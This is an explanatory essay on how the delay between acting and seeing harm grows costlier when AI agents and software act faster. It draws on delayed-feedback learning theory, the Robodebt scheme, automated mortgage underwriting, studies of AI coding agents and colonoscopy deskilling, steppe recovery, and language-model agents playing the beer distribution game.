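The harm from delay depends on how stable the world is. In a *stochastic* setting, the results of each option vary randomly around an average that never changes. In an *adversarial* setting, losses can follow any pattern, including one an opponent designed to mislead the learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári concluded in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay adds to regret in stochastic settings and multiplies it in adversarial ones.

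Their result for stochastic settings is

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that the learner is waiting for at any time. Both regret and Gᵢ are expected values. The learner may repeat a bad choice while it waits, but it catches up once the results arrive, so the extra regret stops growing however long the learner continues.

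This agrees with the committed-share formula. Suppose a plan has n decisions and one option is worse than the best by Δ. Agents make a share sD/T of the decisions before they can react to the first result, so the extra loss, averaged over all n decisions, is at most Δ × sD/T, the committed share times the loss from a bad choice.

For adversarial settings, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learner in turn. Each copy waits for the result of its last decision before making another. With weekly decisions and a one-year delay, this takes 53 copies, and each makes about one decision a year. If f(n) is the limit on regret after n decisions without delay, and G is the largest backlog, the limit becomes

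regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1))

In many problems f(n) grows in proportion to √n, so the delay multiplies the limit by √(G + 1). This factor is about 7 for the official who decides weekly and 725 for the agent that decides every minute. A better method cannot always avoid this increase, because an opponent could change the best option about once a year, just as the previous year's results arrived, so that the learner always acted on outdated information.

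Joulani and colleagues could show that such an increase in regret was unavoidable only when the learner finds out how every option would have done. A ministry usually sees only the results of the scheme it built. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) reduced the regret for adversarial bandit problems from around √((d + 1)Kn) to around √((d + K)n), where K is the number of options and d is the delay, counted in decisions. With ten options and a delay of 52 decisions, this cuts the regret by about two-thirds.

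Their learner copes with delay by changing its choice probabilities slowly. At each step, it raises the probability of any option by a factor of at most 1 + 1/d, so no option becomes even three times as likely over a delay of d steps. Ryabchenko and colleagues use a related idea, splitting regret into a part that comes from ordinary learning and a part that depends on how far the learner's choices drift while it waits for results. This lets them treat delay as a penalty for changing course. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs*, published in October 2026, extends this approach to give a guarantee for every stretch of time, which is useful when the best option changes.

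*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) shows that delay in the adversarial setting adds a term to the regret that grows with the number of decisions, so "multiplied" is slightly too simple. With a constant delay, the regret is around √(Kn) + √(dn), where K is the number of options, n is the number of decisions, and d is the delay counted in decisions. For a learner with ten options, the delay makes regret about three times as large at one decision a week, and about 230 times as large at one a minute. The paper's algorithm works without being told which setting it is in. It starts by treating results as stable, occasionally retries options it has rejected, and switches to a more cautious method if the results stop looking stable.

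These factors can make fast agents look worse than they are. An agent that decides every minute for ten years makes about 10,000 times as many decisions as the weekly official, but its regret per decision is about the same as hers, since both wait a tenth of the period for results. The problem arises when the agent makes the same number of decisions in less time. It would make the official's 520 decisions in less than nine hours, and the first result would arrive a year later.

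Early indicators help in some settings. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studied learners that see an indicator immediately and the loss only later. If the link between the two is stable, regret can depend on the number of possible indicator values instead of the delay. If the minute-by-minute agent has ten options, a soil reading with ten possible values would then reduce its regret by a factor of about 160. If the link can change arbitrarily, the reading does not help in the worst case. The surrogate index also depends on a stable link.

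Real plans don't fit neatly into either setting. The steppe's heavier soils held together for years and then lost their structure, so early results were a poor guide to later ones. This is closer to the adversarial setting, although nobody made the early results misleading on purpose.

### Mistakes that last

A more serious limit is that most regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from every mistake, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out. In the standard model, an action has no permanent effect on the world, and some related models return the learner to the start after each attempt. These assumptions don't fit harms like soil salinity, which remains after the ministry changes its plan.

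The usual goal for a learning algorithm is for its average regret per decision to approach zero. It can achieve that while making any number of serious mistakes, provided they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance each time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions. Those decisions would take 19 years at one a week, but less than 17 hours at one a minute.

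They propose that the agent ask a human mentor before acting in unfamiliar situations, so that it doesn't have to learn from the damage afterward. They prove that this does not work in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The approach can work if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and if actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones. The agent's performance then approaches the mentor's, even as it asks for help less and less often.

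*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers a goal based on total irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single disaster. This suits salt and erosion better, because they ruin land one field at a time. But the agent can only do about as well as its mentor. If the agent had asked the irrigation ministry in 2031 whether to dig the next canal, the ministry would have said yes, because the first crops did not fail until 2034.

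## Has faster execution by software already produced delayed harm?

No documented case yet shows AI agents carrying out a whole public plan, such as an irrigation scheme or a benefits reform. The closest evidence comes from older software that applied fixed rules or statistical models to very large numbers of people. AI coding agents provide more direct evidence, but only about computer programs. Doctors who work with AI may also lose some of their skill, and people with less skill may take longer to notice when a system fails.

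### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government billed hundreds of thousands of people for benefits it wrongly claimed to have overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than AI.

Since 2004 Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. This turned up about 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). Staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that did not settle the matter, ask the employer for details of each payment.

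*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview from the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt. In early 2015 the department proposed to review every mismatch since 2010, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected a wider welfare package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

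The new process was faster partly because it left out the inquiry to the employer. The department wrote to people and asked them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total without giving details, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which officials called *income averaging*. But the law based each benefit payment on what the person had actually earned in that fortnight.

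Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she owed nothing. But if her employer had reported only a total for the year, averaging spread her earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, and she seemed to have hidden A$500 of income a fortnight while claiming.

Like her, around 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that changed from one period to the next, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so officials could have expected the system to average most people's income. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed.

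| Period | Process | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Manual, with inquiries to employers | About 20,000 reviews a year |
| From July 2015 | Manual, under the new rules | 100,000 mismatches in about a year |
| From July 2016 | Limited online release | 1,000 cases |
| From September 2016 | Full online system | About 20,000 opening letters a week |

The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the 20,000 a year that staff had done before automation. The change is often described as a rise from 20,000 debt notices a year to 20,000 a week, or 52-fold, but the yearly figure counts staff reviews and the weekly one counts opening letters, many of which did not lead to a debt. During 2016 the online system sent debt notices to 126,571 people, 8 per cent of everybody who received a debt notice from the department that year.

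Software accounts for only part of the 39-fold increase. In the manual year, staff processed five times as many mismatches as before, probably because they no longer had to contact employers, though extra staff may also have helped. The online system then multiplied that number by about eight.

### How long it took to stop Robodebt

People noticed the harm within about three months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian media ran many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom first learned of the debts from debt collectors. One report was about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister in December and explained what was wrong with averaging. The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the system in the five months to March 2017, according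 to an answer to the Parliament of Australia.

Some officials had known of the problem since late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

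The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Ministers instead defended it and attacked its critics in the media. They could point to some support from the Ombudsman. In April 2017 Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for vulnerable people, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. He recommended a full evaluation and a more gradual expansion rather than a halt.

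Glenn had incomplete information, though. According to the Commission, the Department of Social Services first gave his office a new legal opinion supporting averaging and left out the warning from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the warning with an explanation the Commission found to be untrue.

The government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone in November 2019, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. So the response lag was nearly three years, and the harm lag was about three months. Better monitoring could have saved a few weeks at most.

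By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Only about a quarter of the 400,000 had received an averaged debt from the online system by late January 2017, so ministers could have spared most of the rest by stopping the scheme then.

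Speed greatly increased the number of victims. At the old pace, staff would have reviewed about 63,000 files between September 2016 and November 2019, checking with employers where necessary. But speed did not cause the legal error, and it doesn't explain why ministers kept the scheme after hearing what was wrong with it. It may have exposed the error sooner. Staff had applied much the same rules by hand for a year without a comparable outcry, and the outcry began only once the scheme was sending 20,000 letters a week.

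Compensation took longer than the scheme. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Federal Court of Australia (2026) approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, almost ten years after the first automated letters. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, compared with forecast savings of A$1.7 billion for the entire welfare package.

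The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could have demanded to see the 2014 legal warning, but ministers would still have had to act on it.

### Automated mortgage underwriting

In the mid-1990s, the US mortgage companies Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae introduced software that assessed whether a borrower was likely to repay. A lender could enter an application and get an answer in minutes, whereas a human underwriter might have spent days on the file.

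The software also changed who could borrow. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) covers lending from 1985 to 2015. Human underwriters had paid close attention to the share of a borrower's income that went on debt. In the statistical models, this ratio added little to a prediction of default, so the new systems let people borrow more relative to their income.

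Any harm from automated underwriting was unlikely to appear until house prices stopped rising. While prices are rising, a borrower who cannot make the payments can usually sell the house or take out a new loan, so even a bad loan gets repaid. American house prices peaked in 2006. The share of banks' home loans that were behind on payments rose from about 2 per cent that year to more than 11 per cent in early 2010. Many of those loans were only a few years old, but lenders had been using automated underwriting for over a decade. Models built on records from the 1980s and 1990s had no data on how borrowers behave when prices fall nationwide, because no such fall happened in those decades.

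Some people in the industry blame the software. In American Banker's *Mortgage Industry's Need for Speed Played Big Role in Crisis*, a former Freddie Mac employee traces the roots of the crisis to the introduction of these systems. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but much else changed in American lending between 1996 and 2006.

Foote and colleagues disagree. They find that automated underwriting helped raise the home-ownership rate and encouraged the conversion of rented homes to owner-occupied ones, but had no large effect on house prices. They do give it a smaller role in the boom of the 2000s. Once people expected prices to rise, the technology made it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on that belief, which may have let the boom grow.

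Other economists have found larger effects on house prices, but they attribute these mainly to the new lending rules and much less to quicker processing. Where the software brought new rules, households borrowed more relative to their incomes and house prices rose. Because many lenders adopted the same rules, credit and prices in different places also moved more closely together. A mistake in those rules would have shown up in most markets at about the same time, leaving few unaffected markets for comparison.

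This is much weaker evidence against speed than Robodebt. Clerks applying the same looser rules by hand would have approved fewer loans a day, but lenders could have hired more clerks. The case does show how long a system can run before anybody sees how it performs in bad conditions.

### AI coding agents

Evidence about AI agents themselves comes almost entirely from programming. Agents can finish some software jobs many times faster than people can, but badly organised code often works well at first and causes problems later, when somebody has to change it. Programmers call this *technical debt*.

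The most detailed study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), looked at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. Cursor users often save a file of instructions for the AI with the rest of their project, so He and colleagues searched GitHub for these files to see when each project started using Cursor. They found 806 projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not.

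They then compared how the two groups changed over the same months. For example, if output rose by 50 per cent in the Cursor projects and 20 per cent in the matched ones, they would attribute only the difference to Cursor. This removes the effect of trends common to every project, but not the effect of any special enthusiasm in teams that chose to adopt the tool.

In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent on average, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 per cent. Both were still higher at the end of the six months the study covered.

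Most of the extra warnings seem to have come from speed, because faster work produced more code. Once He and colleagues allowed for a project's size and growth, they found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings. A team that wrote code equally fast without Cursor would probably have collected about as many. However, complexity was about 9 per cent higher than in projects of similar size and growth, so the AI also seems to have written more complicated code than people did.

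More complex projects later grew more slowly, which suggests that the early burst of output did delayed harm. But this can't fully explain why the gain disappeared. By the study's estimates, complexity would have had to rise about threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel Cursor's benefit. Hao He and colleagues think that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using it.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same method to agents that work more independently and submit finished changes for approval. They separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool.

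| Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor (806) | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted an agent as first AI tool (401) | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Adopted an agent after an AI editor (117) | No significant change | No significant change | +43% |

In the last row, complexity rose just as much in projects that did not speed up, which weakens the case that speed is to blame. This row is also the least reliable, because it is based on 117 projects, and their complexity was already unusually high two months before they adopted an agent.

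Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, checked whether teams on these projects had saved written instructions for their AI tools, such as coding standards. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53 per cent in projects without such instructions and by 27 per cent in projects with them. Agents sped up both groups. Written instructions seem to let teams keep the speed with about half the added complexity, but teams that write them may just be more careful in general, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

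These three studies are not fully independent. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu worked on all of them, and the third reuses data from the second.

### Does AI-written code cost more later?

High complexity matters only if it makes later work harder, and the evidence conflicts on whether it does. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading AI models on changing programs that either an agent or a person had already changed once. The models failed more often when they built on an agent's code, but standard measures of code quality did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign of trouble was subtle differences in behavior between the agents' code and the human code, which a scan for complexity would miss.

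*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which one group of programmers wrote code with or without AI assistants, and others then extended it without AI. The trial found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code took more or less effort to extend. Code by people who habitually used AI scored slightly higher on quality. But the trial used earlier assistants working under a programmer's direction, so it is weak evidence about agents that work alone.

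Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, developers changed the agents' files about half as often as the human-written files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12 per cent of later changes to the agents' files and 17 per cent of changes to the human-written files.

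The low rate of repairs is the best evidence against a hidden maintenance burden, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid files they do not understand, or that some of the files may hardly be in use. In either case, the problems would appear later than six months, and the low rate would be a misleading early sign.

Some faults stay in place. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced 484,366 problems that AI tools had introduced into 6,299 projects. Nearly nine in ten were matters of style or structure rather than errors. Of the problems it could track, 22.7 per cent were still there in the latest version. That share is hard to interpret because some of the code was only weeks old and its owners had had little time to fix it.

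In one example, the delay was short. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in Intel's camera software with a named value but never defined the name. The program failed when it reached that line, and a person added the missing definition three weeks later. Somebody could find that fault by running the program, but code that becomes 42 per cent harder to follow doesn't produce an error message.

AI coding tools were widely used before anyone measured their lasting effects on this scale. Cursor introduced its instruction files in mid-2024, and He and colleagues published their results in November 2025. In a 2025 survey cited by Liu and colleagues, 84 per cent of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. The projects in He and colleagues' study had adopted Cursor by March 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Newer agents may write cleaner code, but they also write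 more of it, and in their data the amount of code was the main source of warnings.

### Loss of skill

If people lose the ability to do a job without AI, they may be slower to notice when the AI does it badly, and less able to take over. That would lengthen both the detection lag and the response lag. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many hospitals now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software only advises the doctor, so it is not an AI agent.

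In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations that doctors had done without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the 19 experienced doctors involved. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. That difference would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined without AI.

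The study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the season may have made a difference. Doctors might also have used the software on the patients they were most worried about, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the others. The uncertainty range for the fall was wide too, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, which is quicker than counting patients with adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

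| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while using the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived.

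The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. If so, they would not lose the skill permanently, but they could still perform worse if the software suddenly failed. The Norwegian trial was also small, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline.

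Faster execution had little to do with this loss of skill. The software makes an examination about nine seconds longer, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. The relevant speed is how quickly hospitals adopt the software. Budzyń and colleagues could measure the decline only because the centres still did some examinations without AI. If hospitals had switched every examination to AI at once, the same decline could have gone unmeasured until the software failed.

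Recognition was slow even though the data were available. The Polish examinations took place in late 2021 and early 2022, but the results came out in August 2025. The effect on patients will take even longer to appear, because an adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer. A patient whose doctor missed an adenoma in early 2022 might have no symptoms until the 2030s.

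## Can a fast agent repair damage as quickly as it caused it?

For some plans, AI agents that can do ten years of work in two could also undo it in about two, so a fast rollout would do little lasting harm. But if a plan damages soil, agents could remove what they built within months and the soil would still need decades to recover, if it recovered at all.

### Changes that agents can undo

Software is the easiest case. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so an agent that finds a serious fault can usually restore the previous version within minutes. The repair is harder once the new version has changed people's data or other programs rely on it, but the agent can still do most of the work at its own speed.

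An agent that reassessed a million benefit claims in a week could also reassess them under the old rule in another week. But restoring a payment doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. No Robodebt settlement could reverse a suicide, and the second settlement came more than six years after the government stopped raising the debts.

Even when a change is fully reversible, fast repair helps less than it seems to, because nobody starts the repair until someone recognises the harm. Suppose a faulty rule cuts the benefits of every household it reaches. Clerks would need five years to apply it to a million households, while agents would need a week. Either way, the ministry discovers the fault after three years, stops using the rule, and restores payments in the order households lost them.

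| Who applies the rule | Who reverses it | Households affected | Total time without the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Clerks | 600,000 | 1.8 million household-years |
| Clerks | Agents | 600,000 | 0.9 million |
| Agents | Clerks | 1 million | 5.5 million |
| Agents | Agents | 1 million | 3 million |

Agents that do both jobs leave each household short for three years, exactly as clerks do, but they reach 400,000 more households. The total is lowest when clerks apply the rule and agents reverse it. Fast repair is therefore a good reason to use agents for repairs, but a much weaker one for letting them roll out the plan. Discovering the fault earlier would help far more. If the ministry noticed it after a month, the total in the last row would fall from 3 million household-years to about 83,000.

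### Recovery on the abandoned steppe

Sometimes agents can only remove the cause of the damage and wait. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 was an unplanned test of how long that wait can be. State farm subsidies fell by about 90 per cent, and by 2000 farms had stopped cultivating 19 million hectares in the Kazakh part of the Virgin Lands and 13.5 million in the Russian part, according to Prishchepov and colleagues. Together, these areas are about as large as the land the Virgin Lands campaign had ploughed in its first two years.

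In 2011 Brinkert, Hölzel and colleagues visited fields in central Kazakhstan that farms had abandoned 15 to 20 years earlier. *Spontaneous steppe restoration on abandoned cropland in Kazakhstan* (2015) compares 89 plots on these fields with 62 plots of never-ploughed steppe, each measuring 100 square metres. Livestock grazed one of the two study areas but had been almost absent from the other for about twenty years.

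| | Grazed, never ploughed | Grazed, abandoned | Ungrazed, never ploughed | Ungrazed, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe plant species per plot | 20.5 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| Organic carbon in topsoil | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Plant growth (g per square metre) | 62 | 61 | 50 | 60 |

The abandoned fields grew as much plant matter as the old steppe, but they had only 56 per cent of its typical species where animals grazed and 28 per cent where they did not. If species kept arriving at the same average pace, the grazed fields would catch up 27 to 36 years after abandonment and the ungrazed ones after 54 to 71. Recovery would probably take longer, because some steppe species had not reached a single abandoned plot.

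Two tall grasses had taken over the ungrazed fields. Without grazing animals, dead grass piles up and feeds fires, which favour the same grasses. Brinkert and colleagues leave open whether these fields will ever return to ordinary steppe. The role of grazing is uncertain because the two areas also have different soils. Grazing still had a statistically significant effect after allowing for the soil differences, but it explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in plant species.

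The soil had not fully recovered either. Its organic carbon, which comes from decayed plants and helps keep soil fertile, was about 25 per cent lower than in unploughed steppe. Kurganova et al. (2015) report that abandoned land in Kazakhstan's dry steppe gained an average of 0.93 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year in the top 20 centimetres, though from only six observations. If the shortfall extends to that depth, it is roughly 10 tonnes per hectare, which would take about eleven more years to regain at the average rate. Gains usually slow as soil nears its old level, so full recovery would probably take longer.

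Prishchepov and colleagues cite an estimate that soil erosion across the Virgin Lands released more than 920 million tonnes of carbon. The abandoned land recaptures about 24 million tonnes a year, so recapturing that much would take at least 38 years. But farms mostly abandoned land that was dry, remote or already degraded, and better land might recover faster.

AI agents could help with parts of this by planning where herds should graze, and future robots might sow the missing species. But a restoration project of 9,000 hectares counts as large in North America, and about 25 million hectares of steppe cropland lay abandoned in Kazakhstan and Russia when Brinkert and colleagues wrote. Somebody would have to collect enough wild seed, and the soil would still gain carbon only as plants grew and decayed. Damage can also remain after the engineering is finished. Engineers took eight years to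 rebuild the dam at Sanmenxia, and the riverbed upstream was still metres too high.

### Damage that does not recover

Some losses are permanent. Nobody can bring back a person who has died of mesothelioma, and the topsoil that blew away from Pavlodar would take centuries to form again.

A permanent loss can be hard to tell from a slow recovery at the time, though. Ploughing had broken up the range of the saiga, a steppe antelope, and Prishchepov and colleagues report that inbreeding had raised its death rate by 1990. Poachers then killed most of the remaining animals, and in 2015 Brinkert and colleagues still described the saiga as not having recovered. Kazakhstan has since counted more than a million saiga, and in 2023 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "critically endangered" to "near threatened". Nobody could have safely counted on that recovery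 in 2000. Economists treat the loss of future choices as a harm in itself, even when the damage may turn out to be temporary.

### Why quick correction can overshoot

A fast repair can also do new damage if its effects take time to appear. Suppose groundwater under the irrigated fields is 1 metre too high, and the ministry cuts the water supply to bring it down. The simplest model of correction under delay is

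x'(t) = −K x(t − τ)

Here x(t) is the gap between the water level and its target at time t, and x'(t) is how fast the gap is changing. K is the strength of the correction per year, and τ (tau) is the delay before the correction responds to a gap. If K is 0.6 per year and τ is two years, water that was 1 metre above its target two years ago is now falling at 0.6 metres a year.

The result depends on K multiplied by τ. If the product is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the gap closes smoothly. Above that, the water overshoots and swings back and forth. The swings shrink if the product is below π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is above.

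These limits come from trying a solution of the form x(t) = e^(λt), which turns the equation into λ = −K e^(−λτ). If Kτ is at most 1/e, this has real, negative solutions for λ, and the gap shrinks without swinging. Above 1/e, every solution is complex, so the gap oscillates. When Kτ is exactly π/2, the swings stay the same size, and each full cycle lasts four times the delay.

The table uses a two-year delay and assumes that the water has been 1 metre too high for at least two years when correction begins.

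| K (per year) | Kτ | What happens to the water level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 m too high after 4 years and 0.28 m after 6; never overshoots |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 m too low after almost 4 years, 0.46 m too high after 8, then settles |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 m too low after 3 years, 2.1 m too high after almost 7, and so on, ever further |

In the last row, the water reaches its target after just one year. But the ministry is still responding to the high levels from two years earlier, so it keeps lowering the water.

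Paperwork and slow contractors may have kept K at 0.15. If agents raised it to 1.0, a slow but steady repair could become one that never settles, even though each correction would look sensible given the measurement it was based on.

Agents can avoid this by shortening the delay. If half a year of it is paperwork and they eliminate that, τ falls to 1.5 years and a K of 1.0 is just inside the limit, though the swings would take a very long time to fade. They can also keep track of corrections that have not yet taken effect. An agent that knew the size of the effect and the length of the delay could cut the water supply by the right amount, wait two years, and not overshoot at all. The equation leaves out this tracking, as well as the physical limits that would stop real groundwater from swinging ever further.

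### How people handle delayed effects

People are bad at keeping track of corrections they have made that haven't taken effect yet. The best-known evidence comes from the beer distribution game, a management exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. In the standard version, unsold stock costs 50 cents a case per week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar.

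*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed how people play the beer distribution game. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there. Players' orders still swung wildly, and the swings were larger closer to the factory, a pattern called the *bullwhip effect*. Teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with the best settings.

Sterman found that a rule of this kind described the players well:

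order = expected demand + a × (desired stock − actual stock) + b × (desired orders on the way − actual orders on the way)

A player who took full account of beer already on order would have b equal to a, but on average b was only about a third of a. Sterman compares this to a diner who, still hungry, orders another meal every time the waiter passes and stops only when the first dinner arrives. Most players also blamed outside events for the swings their own orders had caused, which makes the mistake harder to learn from.

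Better information about demand does not eliminate the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how demand would vary, but orders still varied more the further up the supply chain they were placed.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner found similar behaviour with a single player and no supply chain. He asked people to control the temperature of a supermarket's cold store by hand after its thermostat had failed, using a dial that took effect only after a delay. Many players saw no change, turned the dial further, and then had to turn it back when the store became much too cold. Some decided that the dial did nothing. When researchers later gave airline pilots a computer version, just under 30 per cent adapted to the delay and reached the target.

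### AI agents in the beer game

AI agents now often beat people at the beer game, but they do not play it reliably. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to a language model, played the 25-week game 30 times with each model, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent lower than the student teams, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77 per cent lower.

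| Agents | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost. Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences came from the agents. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its own average and more than the students' average. Small differences between early orders changed each player's stock and backlog, which changed the later orders. The variation grew over the weeks and was larger closer to the factory, even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

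Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B choose each order 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer. This did not help, which suggests that the agents had a poor strategy rather than a good one with random errors. Training one shared model on many simulated games, using its experience in all four roles, worked much better. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

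The training worked because a computer can simulate 25 weeks of delayed results very quickly. A ministry could use the same training for groundwater if it had an accurate simulation, but nobody would know what delay to simulate for a new kind of harm. Setting the spending cap requires less knowledge, but Long and colleagues set theirs at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance.

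Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* that DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all gave too little weight to orders already on the way, as people do. The agents' orders varied far less than people's on average, mainly because a few people placed enormous orders. The median variance was between 12 and 23 for the four models, compared with 20 and 31 in two experiments with people.

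Jiang and colleagues replaced a single wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a stronger model. When the players shared no information, that agent's own costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose, because the stronger agent responded more skilfully to orders that were already misleading. Sharing stock levels among the players removed the problem.

Shared information does not always help, though. Long and colleagues found that details of stock and deliveries often made the swings worse.

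Newer models seem to handle delay better. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long's team, reported that older models ran up costs as high as five times those of people, and that newer ones often ordered just enough to bring stock and deliveries up to a fixed target. Sterman's players neglected this bookkeeping. Weak models can still do badly. In a single company trial, *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, they ran up 2.6 times the costs of two human teams that included experienced players. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these tests and may do better still.

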